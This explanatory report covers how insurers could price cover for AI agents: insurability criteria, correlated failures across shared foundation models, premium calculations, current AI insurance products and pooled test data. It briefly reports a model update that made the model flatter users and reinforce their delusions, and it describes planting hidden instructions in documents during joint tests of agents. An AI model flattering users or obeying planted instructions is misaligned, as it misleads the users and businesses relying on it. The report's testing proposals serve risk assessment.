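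Some kinds of ambiguity lead insurers to refuse cover instead of raising the price. In interviews, reinsurers told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would probably still insure an unfamiliar risk, or one that experts disagreed about, perhaps at a higher price. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact or if they couldn't tell how good their information was. A retailer may therefore get an expensive quote if it reports a wide range of test results for its agent, but may be refused cover if it won't say how it ran the tests.

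## Insurability conditions and failures shared by many policyholders

Insurers may cover only part of the risk from a retailer's AI agent, even if the retailer explains exactly how it tested the agent. They also need to know whether hundreds of other policyholders' agents could fail in the same week. Motor insurers face the same kind of accumulation risk from hailstorms.

### Berliner's nine conditions

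Insurance economists often use nine conditions from a 1982 book by Baruch Berliner to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk. Biener, Eling and Wirfs applied them to cyber risk in *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (2015), when data on it was scarce, as data on AI failures is now. They identified 994 cyber incidents in a database of 22,075 publicly reported business losses between 1971 and 2009, reviewed 25 earlier studies, and interviewed insurers and buyers.

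| Condition | What it requires | Verdict for cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses are independent and predictable | Problematic |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst event | Not problematic |
| Average loss | Moderate | Not problematic |
| Loss exposure | Enough losses each year to learn from | Not problematic |
| Information asymmetry | Little adverse selection or moral hazard | Problematic |
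| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it | Increasingly less problematic |
| Cover limits | Buyers find them acceptable | Problematic |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Less problematic |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Less problematic |

Moral hazard is the tendency of a business to take less care once it has insurance.

The most an insurer can lose from a single cause is the total of all the claims it produces, so a thousand policies with $50 million limits could in principle cost the insurer $50 billion at once. Biener and colleagues saw no problem with the maximum loss from cyber incidents, but they based this on losses at individual firms. The median cyber loss was $1.9 million, compared with $6.2 million for the other losses in the database, and a policy with a $50 million limit would have covered 92 percent of the cyber incidents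 in full.

### What tests and contracts can settle

Two of Berliner's conditions each combine requirements that an insurer of AI agents would have to meet in different ways. Tests can make losses more predictable but not independent of one another. They can also show how risky an applicant's agent is before the policy starts, but the insured business needs some other reason, such as a deductible, to stay careful afterwards.

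| What could meet the condition | Condition | How it applies to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Better evaluation | Predictable losses | Tests and claims narrow the estimated frequency |
| Better evaluation | Little hidden information | Tests of each applicant's own system separate careful businesses from careless ones |
| Better evaluation | Affordable premium | A narrower estimate reduces the loading for ambiguity |
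| Contract terms | Survivable maximum loss on one policy | A policy limit caps it |
| Contract terms | Moderate average loss | Limits cut off the largest claims |
| Contract terms | Little moral hazard | Deductibles and required safeguards give the business a reason to take care |
| Neither | Independent losses | Many agents depend on the same few models |
| Neither | Enough loss exposure | Enough similar businesses have to buy cover |
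| Neither | Acceptable cover limits | A limit that protects the insurer may be too low for a large business |
| Neither | Public policy and legal restrictions | Lawmakers and courts decide, for example, whether insurers may pay regulatory fines |

Contract terms that limit an insurer's losses can create other problems. An insurer that cuts its limit from $50 million to $5 million reduces its maximum loss, but a business that could lose $40 million then has to bear most of that loss itself. Biener and colleagues found that cyber policies had so many exclusions that neither side could be sure what they covered.

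### When a shared model fails

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public descriptions of each. They reduced Berliner's list to six criteria. In their judgement, ordinary hallucinations, where a model presents something false as fact, meet all six, because one business's hallucination is usually unrelated to another's.

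They reached a different conclusion about failures at a foundation-model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic whose models other businesses build on. An update could make a model give wrong answers to one kind of question, or a regulator could order the model withdrawn. Either event would affect every business using the model at the same time.

- **Randomness:** met, because policyholders don't choose when a provider fails.
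- **Estimable probability:** partly met, because providers publish reports on their failures, but there are few to learn from.
- **Independence:** not met.
- **Limited maximum loss:** not met, because the number of affected businesses is large and growing.
- **Affordable premium:** not met, because buyers would not pay a premium that reflected the largest shared loss.
- **No intentional loss or moral hazard:** largely met, because policyholders don't control the provider.

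The conclusion about independence is sound, but the conclusions about maximum loss and premiums depend on the policy. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay at most $100,000 a year, it can't lose more than $100 million a year. Its premiums have to cover the expected loss and the cost of holding capital, which together may be far less than the maximum loss.

Leung and colleagues also explain that insurers can't simply treat a provider's failure like a hurricane, because they can estimate a hurricane's damage from its wind speed and path but have no agreed scale for the severity of a faulty model. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports that such failures can also cross industries and countries. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by covering houses in many regions, but spreading coverage this way may not limit losses from a faulty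 model, because a retailer in Ohio and a bank in Spain may both use it.

### Why selling more policies doesn't remove the risk

Xu and colleagues, whose method prices each agent's work from its action record, also give a formula for shared failures. Suppose a shared failure happens in any year with probability q. As an insurer sells more policies, the variance of its average loss per policy approaches

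q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shared-failure year − average loss in an ordinary year)²

If a shared failure has a 2 percent chance each year and costs $100,000 per policy, and an ordinary year costs $5,000 per policy:

- Mean: 0.02 × $100,000 + 0.98 × $5,000 = $6,900
- Variance: 0.02 × 0.98 × ($95,000)² ≈ 177 million
- Standard deviation: √177 million ≈ $13,300

The standard deviation is nearly twice the mean, and the insurer can't reduce it by selling more policies. The table assumes that each policyholder's own luck adds a standard deviation of $30,000.

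| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, without shared failures | With shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $32,800 |
| 100 | $3,000 | $13,600 |
| 10,000 | $300 | $13,300 |

An insurer that charged the mean of $6,900 would gain about $1,900 per policy in an ordinary year and lose $93,100 per policy in a shared-failure year, equal to 49 years of gains. It has an 82 percent chance of seeing no shared failure in its first ten years. In that case, it would estimate a pure premium of $5,000 from its loss history, however many policies it had sold, because all its policyholders went through the same ten years. The 95 percent upper bound on the yearly chance of a shared failure would still be 26 percent. The useful exposure unit for this risk is a year of one provider's service, and insurers will have few of those for a long time.

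Shared failures also make cover more expensive. Suppose the insurer again holds enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, at a cost of 10 percent a year. A 2 percent event is more likely than that, so it needs $100,000 of capital per policy:

$6,900 + 0.10 × $100,000 = $16,900

If each of 1,000 policyholders instead had its own independent 2 percent chance of the same bad year, the 1-in-200-year loss would be only about $8,100 per policy and the premium about $7,700. A shared failure therefore more than doubles the premium, even though the expected loss is the same. Some businesses would refuse to pay $16,900 for $100,000 of cover, as Leung and colleagues expect, but others might accept.

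### How many policyholders depend on the same supplier

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60 percent of the computing services that agents run on. An insurer's policyholders can therefore be spread across twenty industries and still depend on the same few suppliers.

Minor shared failures have already occurred. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly as businesses rely more on agents.

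They argue that the damage is limited because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. A backup is most useful when the main model stops responding, and much less useful when the main model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

Covering businesses that use different AI suppliers doesn't protect an insurer against every shared cause of loss. A court ruling that made businesses liable for their AI agents' advice would affect all of them, whichever model they used. Agents from different companies could also trigger failures in one another, much as automated trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

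There is little evidence on what shared failures cost, and the best figures are old. In Biener and colleagues' data, 167 of the 994 cyber incidents (16.8 percent) were linked to a loss at another firm. These incidents cost an average of $20.8 million per firm, compared with $44.5 million for the others, so they made up only about 9 percent of the total cost. Excluding one $13.3 billion money-laundering case at the Bank of China raises the share to 13 percent. Biener and colleagues suggest that firms notice an attack sooner when it hits several firms, and can share the cost of dealing with it.

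That is mildly reassuring about ordinary cyber incidents, but the data end in 2009, before most businesses had moved their systems to a few cloud companies. A count of incidents also can't rule out a rare event that costs more than all the others combined.

### How often different models make the same mistake

An insurer that covers businesses using models from different developers would spread its risk less than it might expect, because the models often fail on the same questions.

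*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is about 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

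The same happens when models write software. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting among them gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the failures had been independent. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model.

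Better models may not solve the problem of shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design.

An insurer can't put these correlations directly into the variance formula, because the researchers gave every model the same questions at the same time. Suppose two retailers use the same model, and it mishandles one refund request in 10,000. Their customers send that kind of request on different days, so claims arrive at a steady rate that the insurer can price. The shared weakness causes simultaneous losses only if something triggers it for every policyholder at once, such as an update that makes the rare mistake common.

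Shared weaknesses still make it harder to set premiums. If a test misses a weakness in one agent, it will probably miss it in every agent built on a similar model. The insurer's pricing errors would then all be in the same direction and wouldn't average out across policyholders.

### What a test of joint failure would measure

Suppose two agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks and each fails 10. They could fail the same 10 tasks or 20 different ones, and each agent's failure rate would still be 1 percent. If their failures were independent, the expected number of tasks that both fail would be only 0.1. An insurer that receives only the two failure rates can't tell these cases apart, however accurate the rates are.

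Safety engineers often account for failures with a shared cause by dividing a failure rate into a shared part and an independent part. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for three AI agents that vote on an answer. If two agents each fail on 1 task in 1,000 and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, both will fail on about 1 task in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent.

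Comparing agents in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose three agents each fail two tasks, and every pair of agents has exactly one failed task in common. There are two ways this could happen:

- One task defeats all three agents, and each agent also fails one other task alone.
- Three tasks each defeat a different pair, and no task defeats all three.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail only 2.3 percent. But every model got the same question wrong in almost no cases on GPQA, a set of science questions, so an insurer can't apply a figure from one kind of task to another. Testers would also have to check the answer key, because an error in it would make every model appear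 to fail the same question.

A joint test would expose copies of many policyholders' systems to the same problem and record how many fail and how much each policyholder would lose. Testers could cut off access to one provider, replace its model with a faulty version, or plant the same hidden instruction in documents that all the systems read.

Suppose an insurer does this with 200 agents and finds that 30 percent would suffer the $100,000 loss, while the rest would have an ordinary year because their backups or spending limits worked. The average loss in a shared-failure year falls from $100,000 to $33,500. If the chance of such a year is still 2 percent, the standard deviation falls from $13,300 to about $4,000, and the premium, including capital costs, falls from $16,900 to about $8,900.

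The insurer can't get the 2 percent from this test. Like red teaming, the test shows what happens once the trigger occurs. To estimate how often the trigger will occur, the insurer needs other evidence, such as providers' records of past failures.

Jointly testing hundreds of systems would be expensive, so an insurer might first look for agents that seem likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of how differently two models produce their answers. Researchers can calculate it from responses to unrelated prompts, without a set of marked test questions. An insurer also needs to know which model each policyholder uses, but Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same providers. They also estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide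 work full-time on failures among interacting agents.

### When the correlation itself is uncertain

Suppose the insurer's policyholders are split evenly among three model providers, and each provider has a 2 percent yearly chance of a failure that costs each of its users $100,000. The pure premium is still $6,900, but the capital the insurer needs depends on how often the providers fail together.

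| Share of each provider's failures with a cause common to all three | Yearly chance that all three fail | 1-in-200-year loss per policy | Premium with capital costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 0.001% | $36,700 | $10,600 |
| 10% | 0.2% | $36,700 | $10,600 |
| 30% | 0.6% | $100,000 | $16,900 |
| All | 2% | $100,000 | $16,900 |

Separate tests of the three providers would give the same results in every row. An insurer that could not tell 10 percent from 30 percent, and planned for the worse case, would charge $6,300 more. A retailer can't reduce this loading for ambiguity about correlation by testing its own agent more thoroughly.

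The jump between 10 and 30 percent comes from the capital rule, which requires no capital for losses rarer than once in 200 years. In the 10 percent row, the insurer still has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing $100,000 on every policy, and it wouldn't have the capital to pay.

Economists have begun to study this kind of ambiguity, though mostly in other settings. *Correlation Ambiguity, Diversification Fragility, and Insurance Pricing* (Deng and Pang, 2026) examines the correlation between an insurer's claims results and its investment returns. In the model, the insurer knows only a range for the correlation and plans for the worst value in it. As the range widens, the insurer reduces its combined exposure, which is the amount of insurance it sells multiplied by the size of its risky investments. Once that product reaches zero, more ambiguity has no further effect. Insurance prices determine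 how the insurer and its customers share the cost.

Deng and Pang don't model correlation between policyholders, but the problem they study also applies to an insurer of AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of S&P 500 returns since the launch of ChatGPT. A serious AI failure could therefore bring in claims just as the shares the insurer holds lose value. The insurer could prepare by selling less AI cover or holding fewer AI shares, even without knowing the exact correlation between claims and share prices.

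### Exclusions, limits and public backstops

Insurers currently manage accumulation risk with low policy limits and exclusions for failures at model providers, which Trout and colleagues call "blunt (but effective)". In the running example, excluding shared failures would cut the pure premium from $6,900 to $5,000 and remove most of the capital cost. But if a provider failed, each policyholder would bear the extra $95,000, perhaps when its own customers were in trouble too.

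An insurer could instead limit what it pays for any one provider's failure across all its policies. If the limit were $20 million and 1,000 policyholders each lost $100,000, each would receive 20 percent of its loss. The cover would be cheaper, but no business could know in advance how much it would receive, because that would depend on how many others made claims.

Leung and colleagues compare six other arrangements, listed here in the order in which they expect them to appear.

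| Arrangement | What it could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider promises to pay some of its customers' losses | Covers some legal costs, such as copyright claims | Providers won't accept unlimited liability |
| Businesses keep a second provider | Makes one provider's failure less damaging | The backup must have enough capacity |
| Businesses form an insurer that they own | Members pay routine losses together and buy cover for large ones | Works best for similar businesses |
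| Insurers share losses in a reinsurance pool | Spreads a provider's failure across the industry | It is hard to define who should belong |
| Investors buy catastrophe bonds | Brings in money from outside the insurance industry | Nobody has agreed what event should trigger a payment |
| The government pays losses above a set amount | Covers losses too large for private insurers | Political resistance, and weaker reasons to take care |

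If a specified event happens, investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. The event has to be easy to verify, such as a provider being offline for 24 hours. But such an outage might cost policyholders little, and the bond wouldn't pay out if a model approved wrong refunds unnoticed for three months, which could cost them far more. Even in cyber insurance, these bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

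Governments have backed private insurers before. Under the US scheme for nuclear accidents, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility above that. The US also created a backstop for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew cover and some construction projects stopped. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to struggle with AI catastrophes that cost tens of billions of dollars, and want governments to cover much of any loss beyond that. Leung and colleagues think such a scheme is unlikely soon, because no AI failure has yet been large enough to make governments act.

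A government backstop can lower premiums because the government doesn't have to set aside capital for the loss in advance. Suppose private insurers pay the first $40,000 per policy in a shared-failure year and the government pays the other $60,000. The insurer's expected loss is $5,700 and holding capital costs it $4,000, so it charges $9,700 instead of $16,900. The government's expected cost is 2 percent of $60,000, or $1,200 per policy. If the government charges that as a fee, the business pays $10,900 in total.

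If the government charges nothing, taxpayers subsidise every policy, and businesses have less reason to pay for a backup model. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism scheme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, has created moral hazard. Charging a lower fee to businesses whose backups had worked in a joint test would preserve some of the incentive to take care.

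## What current AI policies test, and what a pricing evaluation would report

Several companies already sell cover for AI failures, but they base it on different evidence. Munich Re measures a model's error rate. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) test the customer's system, and Testudo studies lawsuits. Much of the market does no AI testing. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Proeve, Insurance Thought Leadership) describes insurers that add AI wording to a standard technology policy and still set the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims.

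### Insuring a measured error rate

Munich Re has sold its aiSure cover since 2018. In one form, an AI company guarantees its customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re covers what the company owes if the model falls short. Carrier Management (2022) describes a guarantee on software that estimates the health of electric car batteries. Munich Re also backs Barkr, which values luxury goods used as security for loans and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong.

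Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. The insurer's specialists first examine how the customer built and maintains the model and what could go wrong, such as unrepresentative training data. They then use the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform. The page gives no schedule for retesting, but someone has to keep measuring accuracy to know whether a payment is due.

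The insurer Mosaic sells a version of this cover with limits of up to €15 million. The policy pays out when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, and The Royal Gazette reports that the target differs for each customer.

A guarantee like this is easier to price than liability cover because its payout depends on the same error rate that the insurer measures. The insurer doesn't have to estimate how many errors somebody will notice, or how many will lead to a lawsuit that the policy covers.

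Suppose a software company's model reads 100,000 invoices a year for a customer and has misread 2 percent of them in the past. The company guarantees an error rate of at most 2.5 percent and promises $100 for each error above that. At the past rate, the insurer expects 2,000 errors with a standard deviation of about 44, so chance alone will practically never push the total above 2,500. The insurer will pay only if the model gets worse. If there is a 10 percent chance that the error rate doubles to 4 percent, the pure premium is

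0.10 × (4,000 − 2,500) × $100 = $15,000

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about that 10 percent. A Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) presentation distinguishes two ways a model's accuracy can change after training. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because the customer starts buying from suppliers with unfamiliar invoices. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, perhaps because of a new tax rule. Either could affect thousands of invoices at once, so the risk doesn't average out even for a customer with many invoices. An insurer can spread it only by covering many unrelated models.

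Some guarantees don't fix the payment per error. In one of Munich Re's examples, a company promises that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and the insurer pays whatever the customer loses on any the model misses. The insurer has to estimate severity too, but it can start from the customer's transaction records.

An accuracy guarantee does not cover a rare, expensive mistake that barely changes average accuracy. If the model reads a $50,000 invoice as $5 million and the customer pays that amount, the guarantee in the example pays nothing unless the year's errors exceed 2,500. Munich Re's *aiSure™* page says the cover suits frequent, low-severity events. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* lists outages, data breaches and negligent deployment among the risks left to other policies. Counting errors also requires a correct answer to check against, which may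 not exist when an agent negotiates with an angry customer.

Munich Re also sells liability cover for problems such as discrimination and copyright infringement. Payouts under this cover depend on legal claims, so the insurer loses the pricing advantage of a guarantee. Trout and colleagues expect guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI cover.

### Certifying an agent first

AIUC certifies an agent before arranging insurance for it. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, according to Limebear's article *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, published by ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company. Outside testers must check the agent at least every three months for hallucinations, harmful or off-topic answers and unauthorised use of tools. The standard also calls for quarterly attacks on the agent. A certificate lasts 12 months.

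According to AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accredited auditors assess the company's safeguards, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for AIUC, compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 requires a system to reach set scores in performance tests. A pass mark is useful for rejecting bad risks but less useful for setting a price. If the pass mark allowed failure rates of up to 2 percent, an agent that failed 0.1 percent of the time and one that failed 1.9 percent of the time would get the same certificate, although the second failed 19 times as often.

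In February, ElevenLabs (2026) announced the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers harm its voice agents cause, for example by giving a customer incorrect information. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and says such testing produces the "empirical risk profiles" insurers need. The announcement doesn't include a failure count, premium or policy limit.

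If testers had spread the 5,835 tests evenly, each category would have had about 417. Even with no failures, the upper bound on each category's failure rate would be about 0.7 percent, or 1 in 139, by the rule of three. The tests were also adversarial simulations, so they would not show how often the agents fail with ordinary customers.

Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The applicant also chooses its auditor and which agent to certify. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt the company. But Proeve reports that the insurer Beazley issues the policies, so the strength of AIUC's incentive to certify carefully depends on how much of the losses it shares.

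### Testing the system or studying lawsuits

Armilla and the insurer Chaucer began with a warranty-style product and added liability cover in April 2025, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance*. Armilla has since raised its limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla, 2026). The policy covers claims over wrong answers, bad decisions by AI agents, leaked data and property damage, as well as some regulatory fines. Each policy includes a certification of the customer's system and a risk report, which draw on more than 500 earlier evaluations. Armilla's announcement doesn't give a testing schedule.

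Armilla and Chaucer also sell two coordinated policies. Chaucer's covers cyberattacks and outages, and Armilla's covers losses caused by a model's behavior when there was no cyber event. This division could help testers decide which failures to count when estimating claims on each policy.

Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company can give a quote within an hour, using basic facts about the customer's business, AI application and model supplier. That leaves little time to test the customer's own agent. Two retailers using the same model for the same job would probably get similar quotes, even if only one had a firm limit on refunds.

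Testudo's policy pays legal costs and damages when third parties make claims over AI-generated outputs, up to $9.25 million per customer, according to Atrium, one of its backers. The company continually scans US litigation data to see where claims come from. This data can help insurers estimate severity by showing what legal disputes cost. Testudo also reports that generative AI litigation grew 137 percent in a year, but that figure does not account for exposure.

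### What the companies have shown

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe the audited system is, and Munich Re says that a model's quality and stability determine the premium. Neither account includes claims results showing that systems with better scores cost less to insure.

Proeve, who discusses all four companies, has seen no public demonstration that a test result predicts claim frequency and severity well enough to set a price. AIUC's founders have acknowledged part of the problem. Trout, Dattani and Kvist wrote in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that "sophisticated risk modeling for frontier AI systems" was still missing and that AIUC was working on it.

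Insurers may have better evidence that they haven't published. Munich Re in particular has had eight years to compare its estimates with what it paid out. But while that evidence stays private, other insurers can't learn from it, and customers can't tell whether a discount reflects lower risk or a sales decision.

### What a pricing evaluation would report

A pricing evaluation would give the underwriter a number for each part of the premium, in a form the underwriter could later check against claims and correct. The table uses invented figures to show what one might contain for the retailer's agent. The last column is a judgement based on public descriptions, and private audit reports may contain more.

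| Item | Example for the retailer's agent | Part of the premium | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from real logs | 20,000 requests drawn at random from the last three months | Frequency | Common for guarantees, rare for agents |
| Failures defined by the policy | Wrong refunds that the retailer would have to bear | Frequency, severity | Common for guarantees, rare for agents |
| Raw counts and exposure | 6 failures in 20,000 tests; 1 million real tasks a year | Frequency, exposure, ambiguity loading | Rare |
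| Grader errors | Staff rechecked 2,000 runs marked as successes and found no missed failures | Frequency, ambiguity loading | Rare |
| Exact version and permissions | Model, instructions and filters; refunds of up to $200, at most 50 an hour | Frequency, severity | Common for versions, rare for permissions |
| Results from all runs | Three earlier rounds, with 41 failures in 30,000 tests | Frequency, ambiguity loading | Rare |
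| Joint failures | 60 of 200 policyholders' agents failed when testers made a shared model faulty | Accumulation loading | Absent |
| Retest triggers | Every three months, and after any change to the model, instructions or refund limit | Frequency, ambiguity loading | Common on a schedule, rare after every change |
| Later match to claims | Tasks and claims for each tested version, a year later | Frequency, severity, credibility weight | Absent |

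Performance guarantees already come close to the first two items, because the insurer uses the model's past performance and the policy sets the accuracy target. Tests of agents often start from known failures instead. ElevenLabs says it based its test scenarios on documented AI incidents. Such scenarios are good for finding weaknesses but can't show how often those weaknesses matter in normal use. OpenAI's simulated deployment replayed real conversations, which shows that testing from logs is practical.

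AIUC-1 testing produces pass and fail rates for each risk category, according to Limebear. Myctrl.tools' copy of one AIUC-1 requirement, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, lists the risks tested, the method, the findings and the repairs among the contents of a test report. An underwriter would need the findings to include the number of failures and the number of tests. The 6 failures in the example give a rate of 3 per 10,000, with a 95 percent range of about 1.1 to 6.5.

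That range is still too narrow if the grader missed failures. Even if rechecking 2,000 of the roughly 20,000 runs that passed finds no missed failures, the upper bound on their rate is 0.15 percent, or about 30 among all the runs that passed.

Some testers already record exactly what they tested. UMass Chan Medical School runs a programme for assessing AI systems whose reports state the version, configuration, workflow and evaluation dates. AIUC recommends that banks and other financial firms also record an agent's permissions, the value and speed of the transactions it can make, and the time staff need to stop or reverse a mistake. For the retailer, if staff took six hours to notice a fault, the largest possible loss from refunds would be

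$200 × 50 an hour × 6 hours = $60,000

Applicants for AIUC-1 certification fix known gaps before the technical tests begin, which is sensible. The final results should count most because they describe the agent the insurer will cover. But an underwriter should also see the results of earlier rounds, since an agent that passes on its fourth attempt may have passed partly by luck. Applicants are less able to submit only their best results because AIUC runs the tests.

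AIUC suggests that financial firms and regulators track the risk of joint failures by counting how many institutions share a model, platform or data source. An insurer could use those counts to decide where to run a joint test.

If the retailer's model changed the day after a quarterly test, the agent could handle 250,000 tasks before the next one. AIUC-1 already requires internal testing before changes that need formal approval. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a longer list of changes that should lead to a new assessment, including new tools, higher transaction limits and different customers.

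The last item lets the insurer turn the test result into a price. If records from similar agents showed that half of such failures became claims, the retailer's expected frequency would be 1.5 claims per 10,000 tasks. With a million tasks and an average claim of $2,000, the pure premium would be $300,000. Without those records, the insurer would have to guess the proportion, and a guess of one in ten would give a pure premium of $60,000.

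### Who can afford the tests

If each simulated task cost 50 cents to run and grade, a round of 20,000 tasks would cost $10,000, and four rounds a year would cost $40,000. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. If AI insurers did the same, the discount would cover the cost of testing only for businesses with premiums above $160,000. The retailer, whose full premium would be about $429,000, could save $107,000, while a shop with a $20,000 premium could save only $5,000.

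Cyber insurers keep their costs down by scanning a company's systems from the outside. Proeve argues that this won't work for AI agents, because a scan can't show what an agent has permission to do or when it needs a person's approval.

Businesses that use the same platform could share some of the work. Limebear reports that companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75 percent of the AIUC-1 requirements already met. One of them, the property website Immobiliare.it, earned certification in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests.

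Businesses that use the same safeguards may still have different failure rates, because each adds its own instructions, data and permissions. But if 100 small shops used the same refund agent, they could split the $10,000 cost of a large common test and each run a few hundred tasks of their own. An insurer could then use credibility weighting to combine each shop's results with those of the common test.

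### Confidentiality and pooled records

Businesses may not want to give an insurer detailed test results. Proeve says policyholders worry that insurers will use internal data against them in a claim dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look too closely, since an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it could face a claim itself.

A contract could address both problems by barring the insurer from using an honestly reported test failure to reject a claim, and by stating who has to act on a newly discovered weakness and by when. The business would still have to tell the truth about its tests and its agent's permissions.

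A single insurer may also have too few claims to check test scores against. If it covers ten agents that average five claims each per year, it has 50 claims a year. Seven such insurers would together have 350, the number that gave a reasonably clear comparison in the earlier example. To combine their records, they would need to use the same definition of a failure and the same unit of exposure.

Proeve wants an independent organisation to turn test evidence into data for underwriters, acting between insurers and businesses as a credit rating agency does between lenders and borrowers. But as Zeltser notes, companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A testing organisation paid by the businesses it tests would have a similar incentive to inflate its results.

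A non-profit funded by insurers would probably be a better place for the pooled records. Insurers lose money if a test makes dangerous agents look safe, so they have a reason to want accurate results. Property insurance offers a precedent. The Insurance Services Office scores communities on fire protection, and insurers use the scores to set prices. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to share an incident database, argue that AI loss data will go out of date quickly, so an insurer gives up less of an advantage by sharing it.

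The pool could hold the test method, the counts, the system version, the number of real tasks and the later claims, with company names removed. It wouldn't need customer conversations or instructions for repeating a successful attack. Insurers would receive averages for groups large enough to hide any one business.

The pool should also accept results from several kinds of test. AIUC warns that relying on a few testers or methods could create "correlated false confidence", in which one blind spot makes many agents look safer than they are. If the pool recorded which method produced each result, insurers could give more weight to the methods that predicted claims best.
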